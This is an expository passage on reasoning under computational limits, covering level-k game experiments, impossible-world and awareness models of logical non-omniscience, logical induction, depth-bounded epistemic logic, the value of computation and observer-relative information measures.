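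Kneeland estimated that 93 percent of her subjects were rational, and 71 percent were also confident that others were. Only 44 percent held the next layer of belief, and 22 percent held at least one more. Common knowledge of rationality requires every layer, so most of her subjects fell well short of it. We can't tell why from these figures, because a subject in position 1 who ignores the change may have failed to trace it round the ring, or may have traced it and concluded that someone along the way would miss it.

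Experimenters can separate these explanations by replacing the other players with computers and telling the subject that the computers play perfectly. She then has no reason to doubt them, so if she still stops early, it is probably because she cannot or will not reason further. Experimenters can also keep the game the same and change the opponent, as Alaoui and Penta did.

With the small bonus, the science students and high scorers averaged 17.3 against their own group and 18.0 in the third condition. At least some of them could evidently reason further than they did against opponents they thought weaker. This supports the explanation based on doubt, although the difference was small and the large bonus produced no clear pattern. The other group chose about the same numbers against everyone. In the model, this means their own reasoning was the limit. That limit wasn't fixed, since their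 average fell by more than one when the bonus went up.

A low number is not simply a sign of ability, either. The humanities students and low scorers chose lower numbers on average than the supposedly stronger group in every condition. *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game* (Acikgoz et al.) compared financial professionals with students in a similar game. The professionals chose lower numbers, although the two groups had similar scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Among the students, those with higher scores tended to choose higher numbers, the opposite of what we would expect if low numbers mainly reflected reasoning ability.

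Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game may also affect a person's estimated level of reasoning enough to make the estimate invalid, and they propose a new kind of ring game to deal with the problem. Someone classified as a level-2 reasoner in one game may therefore not be classified as one in another.

Doubting other people's reasoning was also profitable in Alaoui and Penta's experiment. Given what the students chose, the best number was usually 17 or 18. In nearly every condition, a student who worked out the equilibrium and chose 11 would have earned less than with any other number.

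## How can a player be uncertain about a mathematical fact?

Suppose someone asks Alice, who has only pencil and paper, whether N = 999,985,999,949 is prime. N has 40 binary digits, and a computer would settle the question at once. N is composite, since it equals 999,983 × 1,000,003. But if Alice tried dividing N by each prime in increasing order, 78,497 divisions would fail before one worked, because the smaller factor is the last of the 78,498 primes below a million.

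In the standard model, Alice knows the answer once she has read the number, because N is composite in every state. Theorists have changed the model in two ways to avoid this. Some add states in which N is prime, although such states are impossible. Others keep the original states but require more of Alice before she counts as knowing something.

### Before and after the calculation

Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher whom *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents* credits with naming logical omniscience, defended the first change in 1975, and the logician Veikko Rantala developed it further. They let a player consider impossible worlds, states in which some logical or mathematical falsehood is true. Alice begins with two states in one cell, one where N is composite and one where N is prime. As in the standard model, she knows only what is true in every state of her cell, so she doesn't know whether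 N is prime. Finding the factor 999,983 splits her cell, just as looking at a card would, and she discards the impossible state in which N is prime.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed the second kind of change in 1987. They give Alice a list of sentences that she is aware of. She knows a sentence only if it is on her list and true in every state she considers possible. In 1994, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi replaced the list with a program that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for a sentence. Alice knows the sentence if the program returns "yes". For example, a program that tries only the 168 primes below 1,000 as divisors of N returns "?" for "N is composite".

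| Approach | Before the calculation | After the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | Alice considers a state in which N is prime and one in which it is composite | Only the state in which N is composite remains |
| Awareness | N is composite in every state she considers, but the sentence is not on her list | The sentence is on her list |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her program answers "?" | Her program answers "yes" |

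In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare these approaches and a cruder one in which the modeler lists what the player knows. They point out that in the awareness model, Alice never considers it possible that N is prime. The only reason she doesn't know that N is composite is that she can't work it out. In the impossible-worlds model, she really is unsure whether N is prime, which is how most people would describe her.

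### What the approaches can represent

All four approaches can represent any state of knowledge, in the sense that for any finite set of sentences, even a contradictory one, each approach has a model in which the player knows exactly those sentences. With impossible worlds, the modeler gives her a single impossible state in which only those sentences are true. In the awareness approach, the modeler has her consider no states possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the states she considers possible, so she knows exactly the sentences on her awareness list.

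The drawback of letting a player's knowledge be any set of sentences is that none of the five rules that partitions obey has to hold.

| Rule for partitions | How it can fail for Alice |
|---|---|
| What she knows is true | Her program calls n prime if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The number 341 passes, but it is 11 × 31 |
| She knows "A and B" exactly when she knows A and knows B | She has proved two lemmas and never put them together |
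| She knows anything that is true in all states | N is composite in every consistent state, and she doesn't know it |
| If she knows something, she knows that she knows it | "N is composite" is on her list, but "I know that N is composite" is not |
| If she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't | Her program answers "?" about N, and "?" again when asked whether she knows |

A modeler can keep most of the rules. In the model with two states, Alice knows that she doesn't know whether N is prime, which Halpern and Pucella find reasonable. All five rules hold there if "all states" includes the impossible one, but the third fails if it includes only the states that could be real. This is the mildest way to make her uncertain, and it leaves the information partition intact.

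The approaches are no longer equivalent when the model includes probabilities, because a player must then consider at least one state possible. In an awareness model, all the probability falls on consistent states, so "N is prime" has probability 0, whatever is on Alice's list. She may fail to know that its probability is 0, but she can't assign it a probability of 7 percent.

If the model includes impossible worlds, a player can assign any probability between 0 and 1 to a mathematical sentence, and no other restriction applies. Suppose she gives probability 0.83 to a state in which the number N is only composite, 0.07 to one in which it is only prime, and 0.10 to one in which it is both. "N is composite" then has probability 0.93 and "N is prime" has probability 0.17, which add up to 1.10. To get sensible betting odds, the modeler has to require that exactly one of the two sentences is true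 in each state.

Halpern and Pucella advise choosing an approach according to why the player lacks the knowledge. If she has never thought of the question, awareness fits well. If she uses a definite procedure, such as a known set of rules for decoding intercepted messages, algorithmic knowledge fits better. If the obstacle is computational but the procedure is unknown or unimportant, as when Alice wants to know only whether an eavesdropper has decoded her message, an awareness model or a plain list is enough. For a person wondering whether a number is prime, they recommend impossible worlds.

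### Which impossible worlds?

The modeler still has to say what these worlds are like, including whether 999,983 × 1,000,003 still equals N in a world where N is prime. If it does, Alice could spot the contradiction by looking closely. If it doesn't, multiplication works differently in that world, even though Alice understands multiplication.

To model this kind of uncertainty, Hintikka proposed using Rantala's urn models. These treat a claim such as "some two numbers multiply to N" as a series of draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. Someone who makes only a few draws may not notice the change.

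Halpern and Pucella suggest a simpler method, based on the observation that people describe situations without spelling out every detail. If Alice cares whether each of three numbers is prime, the modeler includes a state for each of the eight combinations of answers, although seven are mathematically impossible. A quick test then removes the states that she would reject at a glance. It might remove those in which 3 is not prime but keep those in which 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is not prime. As she calculates, the test becomes stricter and removes more states.

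Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, avoids the question by showing that the states can be inferred from the player's choices, as economists already do with probabilities and utilities. Suppose N is composite, and Alice would pay $10 for a certain $10 but only $9.30 for a ticket worth $10 if N is composite. A logically omniscient buyer would value the two equally, because both pay $10 in every consistent state. If Alice cares only about average winnings, we can explain her choices by adding an inconsistent state in which N is prime and giving it probability 0.07.

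The representation exists under very weak conditions on preferences. In an earlier working paper, Lipman argued that this gives a player's logic the same basis as her utility function. No logic of imperfect reasoning is clearly the right one, so he infers the player's logic from her behavior.

The weak conditions also limit what the theorem can do. We can use it to describe Alice once we know what she would pay for every ticket, but not to work out what she would pay for a ticket on a different number, or how her prices should change when she has tried a hundred primes. Halpern and Pucella make a related complaint, that neither Hintikka nor Lipman explains how to generate the impossible worlds even in a case as simple as primality.

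### Never having thought of the question

Alice is at least aware of the question about N. Economists have paid more attention to players who are unaware of something, such as a firm that has never imagined a new kind of competitor. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under three conditions that seem natural, standard models cannot represent such players. U(E) denotes the event that a player is unaware of E.

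- If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of U(E).
- She never knows U(E), since she would have to have E in mind.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By the second condition, she is unaware of U(E) too.
2. By the first condition, applied to U(E), she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
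3. By the third condition, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state.
4. In a standard model, she knows anything that is true in every state. She therefore does know that she doesn't know U(E), which contradicts step 2.

So she can't be unaware of anything. Dropping the rule used in step 4 doesn't help much if she still knows the consequences of whatever she knows, because a player who is unaware of something would then know nothing. The sentence in step 3 is true in every state, so it follows from anything, and if she knew even one thing, she would know that sentence too.

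Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, reply that this does not rule out standard models. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them. According to *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), Fritz and Lederman require the three conditions to hold only in a special set of states, which can be thought of as the states that could be real. Step 3 then fails, because there may be a state that the player considers possible but that could not be real, in which she knows U(E). "She doesn't know U(E)" is then not true in every state, so she doesn't have to know it. Fritz and Lederman prove that such models exist.

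Their reply answers the theorem convincingly, since it is hard to see why a state that could never be real should obey rules about real players. But the predominant approach, according to *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), uses several lists of states at once. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) keeps a single list and changes the definition of knowledge instead.

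Fritz and Lederman's models keep the rule that a player knows whatever is true in every state. If N is composite in every state, Alice knows that N is composite. To represent her as uncertain, their models need a state in which N is prime, just as other models do.

The same problem affects a more recent proposal. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) count a person as ignorant of whether a sentence is true if she does not grasp its topic, even if the sentence is true in every state. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, William III of England could consider whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore ignorant of whether "England can avoid a nuclear war with France, or it cannot" is true, although it is a truth of logic. This account works well for someone who has never heard of prime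 numbers, but Alice knows what a prime number is, so she does not count as ignorant if N is composite in every state she considers.

### Where the probabilities come from

Impossible worlds allow Alice to assign a probability of 7 percent to N being prime, but they don't explain why 7 percent is better than 70. The laws of probability don't help, because they allow only 0 or 1, as with Savage's digit of π. This is because, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it.

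Alice could instead estimate the probability that N is prime from the proportion of similar numbers that are prime. About 7 percent of odd numbers of this size are prime. N ends in 9, so it is not divisible by 5, and its digits add up to 98, so it is not divisible by 3. Of the odd numbers of this size that pass both checks, about 14 percent are prime. If Alice tries the rest of the primes below 1,000 and none of them divides N, the proportion rises to about 45 percent. After trying 78,497 primes without finding a divisor, she would be almost certain that N was prime, even though the next prime divides it.

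Each of these figures is reasonable for someone who has done only that much work. It is hard to say in general which patterns a reasoner should have noticed. *Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced the idea that Garrabrant and colleagues summarize, gives an answer based on a stock market.

Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices of these shares, and she is willing to buy or sell at those prices. A separate process slowly proves theorems and publishes them. Traders are programs that look at each day's prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if her possible winnings grow without limit while her possible losses do not. The logical induction criterion is then:

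A reasoner's prices must be such that no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

"Efficiently computable" means roughly that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose that every day the reasoner considers a new digit of π, too remote for anyone to calculate in time, and prices the sentence "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who keeps selling these shares makes 20 cents a day on average, and if she is careful about how much she stakes, she exploits the market. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents.

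Primality is different because a program can test whether an n-digit number is prime in a time that grows like a power of n, as computer scientists have known since 2002. If the question on day n is about an n-digit number, a trader can work out the answer and bet on it, so the prices have to become accurate.

To decide whether a trader's losses are bounded, we need to know what her shares might be worth before anyone has proved or refuted the sentences she bet on. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the definition uses every assignment of truth and falsehood that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and is consistent with the theorems published so far. These assignments are in effect impossible worlds, and N is prime in some of them until the published theorems rule that out.

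Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion. Its probabilities then have several attractive properties:

- The price of each sentence settles down to a limit, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will not appear for years.
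- The current price of a sentence is close to the reasoner's own estimate of its price at a later date. She may expect a calculation to change her mind, but she can't predict in which direction, just as with ordinary evidence.
- Suppose a sentence refers to its own price and is true exactly when that price is below 50 cents on day n. The price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

The last property matters for games. When a player in the heads-or-tails game tries to predict an opponent who is predicting her, certainty about the outcome would lead to the same kind of contradiction, and a price near 50 cents avoids it.

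These guarantees all concern the long run. In the limit, "N is composite" has probability 1, but the criterion doesn't restrict its price today. We could set every price for the first million days arbitrarily and the reasoner would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can win only a limited amount in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program wastes resources, has poor bounds on how fast it improves, and does not choose what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The criterion is therefore best seen as a definition of good reasoning in the long run, which doesn't determine how Alice should bet on N this afternoon.

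### Learning to choose without knowing

Even good probabilities don't fully determine what a player should do. To maximize her expected payoff, she needs to know what would happen if she chose each option, including the ones she won't choose. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a logical inductor's probabilities are unreliable for this purpose unless the player sometimes chooses at random, a requirement they find unsatisfactory. Their theory instead judges a player only by the rewards she actually receives.

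Suppose that in every round Alice gets a new random odd number with 40 binary digits. She can take either a ticket that pays $1 if the number is composite or a sure amount x, which varies between 0 and $1. In each round she also estimates how much she will receive. Alice considers various hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She is a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two requirements:

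1. In the long run, her estimates are not too high on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have tested it by following its advice again and again, and its rewards must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

The hypothesis "take the sure amount" promises x, and Alice always receives x when she follows it, so she can never accumulate evidence against it. Her estimate must therefore be at least x from some round onward. The hypothesis "take the ticket" promises 92 cents. About 93 percent of these numbers are composite, so the ticket pays slightly more than that on average, provided that the rounds in which she tests it are not unusually rich in primes. Her estimate must therefore eventually be at least 92 cents as well.

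By the first requirement, she must earn these amounts on average. If she can't factor the numbers, she can do so only by taking the ticket when x is small and the sure amount when x is large. As more hypotheses are added, with promises closer to the true average, the value of x at which she switches approaches 93 cents. She then bets as if each number were composite with probability 0.93, although she never assigned a probability to anything.

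Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent, which holds an auction among its hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid, determines Alice's choice and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting too much runs out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis try again from time to time. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra time is unavoidable. Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantees about any particular round.

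When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each receives in the long run at least the most it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this minimum is the approximate long-run result for some pair of agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, the minimum is 1, so two agents can learn to cooperate almost always and receive about 3 each.

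This is surprising because the agents care only about the current round, in which defecting always pays one point more. Cooperation can survive if they test defection in the same rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 3.5 then earns only 1 whenever an agent tests it, because the other agent is defecting too, so its record falls far short of its prediction. If one agent tested defection independently of the other, it would usually earn 4. Cooperation therefore depends on the tests happening to coincide, which the agents have no reason to change, and the theorem equally allows a long-run result close to constant defection.

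### Muddy children with limited depth

Common knowledge also requires players to reason about one another's knowledge. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) model players who can follow chains of "I know that you know" only up to a certain length. The depth of a sentence is the number of "knows" nested inside it. "Bob is muddy" has depth 0, and "Bob knows that he is muddy" has depth 1. Each player also has a depth, and she knows a sentence only if her depth is at least that of the sentence and the sentence is true in every state she cannot rule out.

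They apply this to a well-known puzzle. Alice, Bob and Carol all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others but not herself or himself. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. Carol then says that she doesn't know whether she is muddy, and Bob says the same about himself. With unlimited reasoning, Alice can now work out that she is muddy:

1. Suppose Alice were clean. Bob would then see mud only on Carol.
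2. Bob would reason that if he were clean too, Carol would have seen no mud at all, and would have known from the father's announcement that she was the muddy one.
3. Carol didn't know, so Bob would have concluded that he was muddy.
4. But Bob said he didn't know. Alice must therefore be muddy.

In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, taking in an announcement reduces a player's depth by the depth of the announcement. Carol's and Bob's announcements each have depth 1.

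| Alice's depth | After Carol's announcement | After Bob's announcement | Does she find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She could not take it in | She could not take it in | No |
| 1 | 0 left | She could not take it in | No |
| 2 | 1 left | 0 left | Yes, if she also knows enough about Bob |

With k muddy children, a child can solve the puzzle only if her depth is at least k − 1 and she knows it. These conditions are sufficient if she also knows that a second child knows his depth is at least k − 2, that he knows that a third child knows her depth is at least k − 3, and so on. In the example, Alice has to know that Bob's depth is at least 1. If it might be 0, he might not have followed what Carol said. He would then have said "I don't know" even if Alice were clean, so she could learn nothing from his answer.

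Arthaud and Rinard had to decide what happens to a child who can't follow an announcement. If every announcement reduces everyone's depth, a child with too little depth ends up knowing nothing, not even what she knew before. If such children ignore the announcement instead, they can still learn what children with greater depth deduced from it. The logic Arthaud and Rinard prefer avoids both problems by adding, for each state, a copy in which nobody made the announcement. Children who couldn't follow the announcement can't tell the original state from its copy. The number of states can double with each announcement, so the logic takes a lot of computation to use.

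Limited depth also weakens the rules about knowing what one knows. A player with just enough depth to know a sentence may not have the extra level needed to know that she knows it. For the same reason, common knowledge is impossible among such players. Suppose everyone has depth 2 in every state. Everyone knows that N is composite, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and a third layer also holds, but a fourth would need depth 3.

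The first layer remains, however. "N is composite" has depth 0, so if it is true in every state, even a child who can't think about other people's knowledge knows it. To make her unsure, the modeler would again have to add a state in which N is prime.

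## What is a computation worth to a single decision-maker?

Once a model includes a state in which N is prime, factoring N can change what Alice does, so it can be worth something to her. Suppose she can take either $9.50 for certain or a ticket that pays $10 if N is composite. She still gives N a 7 percent chance of being prime, so she values the ticket at $9.30 and takes the $9.50. If she could factor N first, she would take the ticket when N turned out to be composite and the $9.50 when it didn't. Before factoring, she would expect

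0.93 × $10 + 0.07 × $9.50 = $9.965.

She should therefore pay up to 46.5 cents to have N factored. This is the ordinary value-of-information calculation, except that the information comes from arithmetic instead of an observation.

### Choosing what to compute

Ronald Howard published his theory of the value of information in 1966. Two years later, James Matheson noted that it also applies to calculations (Hay, Russell and colleagues, *Selecting Computations*, 2012). A decision-maker can choose calculations by how much they are likely to improve a decision. The statistician I. J. Good independently suggested the same idea for chess programs, which can examine only a few of the possible lines of play. Reasoning about what to compute is now called metareasoning.

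Eric Horvitz developed the idea for medical diagnosis in 1987. Calculating exact probabilities in a large network of diseases and symptoms is NP-hard, and a patient may get worse while the computer works. His paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* defined the net value of a computation as the gain in expected payoff from a better action, minus any losses caused by the extra computation. A rough method that finishes in time can therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. Besides delay, Horvitz considered what a doctor may lose if she can't follow the machine's reasoning.

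A calculation may be useful only as the first of several, so Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald included later calculations in its value. Let V(b) be a player's best expected payoff if she acts now, given her current beliefs b. In the definition that *Learning to select computations* (2017) attributes to them, the value of computation c is

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − E[cost].

Here b′ denotes her beliefs when she stops, if she performs c and then continues optimally. The cost includes c and everything she computes afterward. Stopping has a value of zero, so she keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value.

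To use the formula exactly, she would have to plan all her later calculations before starting the first. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this as intractable, because optimality at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above. Russell and Wefald avoided most of this work by valuing each step as if it were the last. In their one-step version, b′ is her belief right after c, and the only cost is that of c.

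Valuing a computation as if it were the last one can go badly wrong. Suppose a player can take $60, or a ticket that pays $100 if two programs print the same digit. Each program prints 0 or 1, she thinks all four combinations are equally likely, and running a program costs $1. After running one program, she would still think the digits match with probability 1/2, so she would still take the $60. The one-step value of the first run is therefore −$1, and if she relied on this value, she would never start. But if she ran both programs, she would get $100 half the time and $60 the other half, for an average of $80 before costs. The full value of the first run is therefore 80 − 60 − 2 = $18.

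Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the optimal rule does too, because taking one step and then stopping already beats stopping now. The one-step rule tends to stop too early, since it often takes more than one calculation to change a decision. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, themselves call the assumption "untenable in general". Yet it is evidently good enough for some problems, since their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way but examined far more of them.

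### How long to think, and about what

Hay and colleagues also found a limit on how much an optimal player computes. If every step costs the same, the average number of steps is at most the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by the cost of one step. Alice would gain 46.5 cents from knowing whether N is composite, so at a tenth of a cent per step she should take no more than 465 steps on average.

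A player who follows the best possible rule can still use more computation on a decision than it was worth. Suppose she is choosing between a treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. She can run simulations of the new treatment. A success followed by a failure returns her beliefs to where they started, so if another simulation was worth running before, it still is. Long runs of such pairs are very unlikely but possible, so she may run many simulations before she decides.

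The value of a calculation can also depend on options it reveals nothing about. In an example from Hay and colleagues, rescaled here to dollars, option A pays either −$150 or $150, and option B pays either $25 or $175. Each option's two payoffs are equally likely, and finding out what either option will pay costs $20. Option C pays a known amount.

| Option C pays | Expected payoff if she investigates A first | Expected payoff if she investigates B first |
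|---|---|---|
| $0 | $105.00 | $101.25 |
| $100 | $113.75 | $120.00 |

When C pays nothing, investigating B alone is useless, because the player would choose B even if it paid only $25. But when C pays $100, learning that B pays only $25 would make her switch to C. A player therefore can't give each calculation a fixed score and always start with the highest-scoring one.

Someone who stops gathering information early can also look prejudiced. Halpern and Pass consider a person who reads a series of reports, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and then guesses the truth. If reading takes effort, she will at some point be confident enough that the next report isn't worth reading. Her guess then depends entirely on the early reports, much like the well-known tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

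Halpern and Pass explain the status quo bias in a similar way. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new professors did. Those with a tolerable plan knew what it was like, and studying the others may not have been worth their time. These explanations are plausible, but Halpern and Pass do not measure how much effort reading or comparing takes, and someone who disliked change would behave the same way.

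### Paying to learn about a program

Russell and Wefald's formula gives the value of doing a calculation. Halpern and Pass ask how much a player should pay for a fact that would make her calculations easier or more accurate. Companies, for example, pay to learn about faster manufacturing processes.

In their model, a state records the ordinary facts and also what each program outputs and how long it runs. Some of these records are mathematically false, like the state in which N is prime. "This program always gives the right answer" is then an event like any other, and the player can assign it a probability and later learn whether it is true. If she learns which cell q of a partition contains the true state, the value of this computational information is

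Σ Pr(q) × sup E[u(M) | q] − sup E[u(M)].

Here u(M) is her payoff from using program M, including any utility she loses by running it, and "sup" is the best payoff she can get by choosing among the programs. With infinitely many programs, there may be no best one, only a payoff that she can get as close to as she likes. In this formula, she chooses her program after she gets the information. Halpern and Pass also give a version in which she chooses beforehand.

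Halpern and Pass apply the formula to a player who is asked whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. She earns 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing, and has time for 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. She is certain that some program always answers correctly within that limit, but doesn't know which. If someone tells her, she will earn 10, so the value of being told depends on how well she could do alone. Halpern and Pass don't give the payoff for a wrong answer, so suppose she loses 10.

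| How someone chooses the number | What she could do alone | Her expected payoff | Value of being told the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all numbers below 2⁴⁰ | Always say "composite" | about 9.25 | at most 0.75 |
| Prime or composite with equal probability, and any composite equally likely | Say "composite" if it is even and "prime" if it is odd | about 5 | at most 5 |
| Prime or composite with equal probability, and composites have only large factors | Pass | 1 | 9 |

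Halpern and Pass put the value at close to 9 whenever primes and composites are equally likely. Based on the second row, this seems too high unless the composites are hard to recognize, because about half of all composite numbers are even and so easy to spot. The value also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer being at least 8, since with a smaller penalty guessing would be better than passing.

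A tip about one program is usually worth much less. In the last case, if she thinks a program has a 1 percent chance of being the right one, learning whether it is would be worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

In their other main example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the player has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Her chance of opening the safe is 2⁻²⁰, so her expected payoff is about 95 cents. If someone tells her the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, so she can try them all and her expected payoff rises to $1,000,000. Yet the 20 digits are no evidence about the secret number. Each of the thousand possibilities still has a probability of 0.001, so a calculation based only on those probabilities would value the digits at zero.

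The safe is a less serious problem for standard theory than it seems. Its combination is an ordinary fact that a player might not know, and trying a combination is a physical action. A standard modeler could limit the player to 2²⁰ attempts and reach the same figure. Limiting attempts wouldn't work for an encrypted file that only one key turns into readable text. A standard player would know the secret as soon as she saw the file, so 20 digits of the key would be worth nothing to her.

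### Conversations

Sometimes a player can ask questions before she acts. Suppose she earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Without questions, she is right one time in a hundred, so her expected payoff is 1. With seven yes-or-no questions, she can halve the possibilities each time, find the number and earn 100, so the questions are worth 99 to her.

Now suppose the informant multiplies two large primes, sends her the product, and offers to reveal the number if she sends back the factors. If calculation took no effort, this conversation would be worth 99 too. If factoring takes too much computation, she won't attempt it, and the conversation is worth 0 or close to it.

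When calculation takes no effort, a conversation is worth as much to a decision-maker as reading the transcript of the best conversation she could have. In the factoring example, that transcript contains the secret number, so reading it would still be worth 99. But she has to produce half of the transcript herself. Halpern and Pass therefore define the computational value of a conversation as her best expected payoff when she can talk to the informant minus her best expected payoff when the informant is silent. Both payoffs account for the computation needed to work out what to say and interpret the replies.

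This definition gives a new way to understand zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover may want to show that a number x has a square root modulo n, meaning some w whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for large n without knowing n's factors. The prover knows w, and they repeat the following steps (all arithmetic is modulo n):

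1. The prover picks a random number r and sends r².
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads she asks for r, and on tails she asks for r × w.
3. She squares the reply. On heads it should equal the number from step 1, and on tails it should equal that number times x.

If x had no square root, no prover could have correct answers to both questions, because dividing one answer by the other would give a square root of x. A prover making a false claim therefore fails each round with probability at least 1/2, and passes all 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million.

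The verifier could have written the record of these rounds herself. She would guess the result of the coin toss, pick a reply at random, and work backward to a first message that fits. If she guessed wrong, she would discard the round and try again, so each round would take about two tries. Cryptographers call a program that does this a simulator, and when they say that the proof reveals nothing else, they mean that a simulator exists.

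Halpern and Pass state this as a theorem about payoffs. If a verifier already knows that the statement is true, a conversation with the prover is worth no more to her than a computer that is faster by a factor that depends on how much longer the simulator takes. She could do anything alone, by running the simulator, that she could do with the prover's help. In the square-root example, the prover is worth at most about as much as doubling the speed of her computer. The theorem assumes that she knows every program's output and running time and never prefers a longer calculation. Halpern and Pass leave the proof to a longer version of the paper.

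### Paying for observation but not deduction

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims set out the theory of rational inattention, pointing out that much information is freely available but people have limited capacity to take it in. In a common version, a player chooses what to observe, and the model subtracts from her payoff an amount proportional to how much the observation reduces her uncertainty. The model measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible states, where p is the probability of each state.

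The investor choosing between a stock and a bond initially assigns probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to the two states, an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Learning the state raises her expected payoff by 4/3. At a price of 1 per bit, her net gain from learning it would be about 0.41, although she might do better with a cheaper, less reliable signal.

This theory assumes that once the investor has a signal, she updates her probabilities correctly and finds the best action without effort. If she has read the number 8,051, she already assigns probability 1 to its being composite. Her entropy on that question is zero, so she would pay nothing for a computation that answers it.

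One could try to repair this by adding impossible states, but entropy would still be a poor measure of effort. If a player thinks a number is equally likely to be prime or composite, finding out removes one bit of uncertainty, whether the number has 5 digits or 500. Entropy would therefore treat a few seconds' work the same as a calculation she could never finish by hand.

### Information for a limited observer

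In 2008 the computer scientist Samson Abramsky asked why we compute. The natural answer is that we want to gain information, even though the input already implies the output. This is a puzzle in Shannon's theory, because the output of a deterministic calculation can't have more entropy than its input. Some researchers have responded by making the amount of information depend on what an observer can compute.

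In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods an observer can use. The V-information that X provides about Y is how much seeing X reduces the observer's uncertainty about Y, when the observer uses the best method in V in each case. Suppose X is equally likely to be a prime or a composite number with no small factors, and Y is whether X is prime. If V contains only methods that check for small factors, X provides no information about Y. If V includes a fast and reliable test for primes, X provides one bit. Writing the factors next to each composite number would also give one bit to an observer who can only check for small factors, even though the factors are determined by the number.

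Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also separate what such an observer can learn from what looks random to her. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit T. They choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. A repetitive pattern has little of either, while a series of coin tosses has high entropy and hardly any epiplexity.

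A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If it turned a 100-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output would be at most 100 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to fast programs, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is almost nothing. Their proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

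A deterministic calculation can also produce structure for an observer to learn. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play board games better than any human, starting from the rules and no human games. What it learned takes a lot of space to store, but by the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning method are short. Finzi and colleagues count such structure as information for an observer who can't work out everything the rules imply.

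Their evidence for large amounts of epiplexity is mostly experimental. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees only very slow growth. For real data, they rely on estimates from training neural networks, such as how far a network's errors exceed their final level over the course of training.

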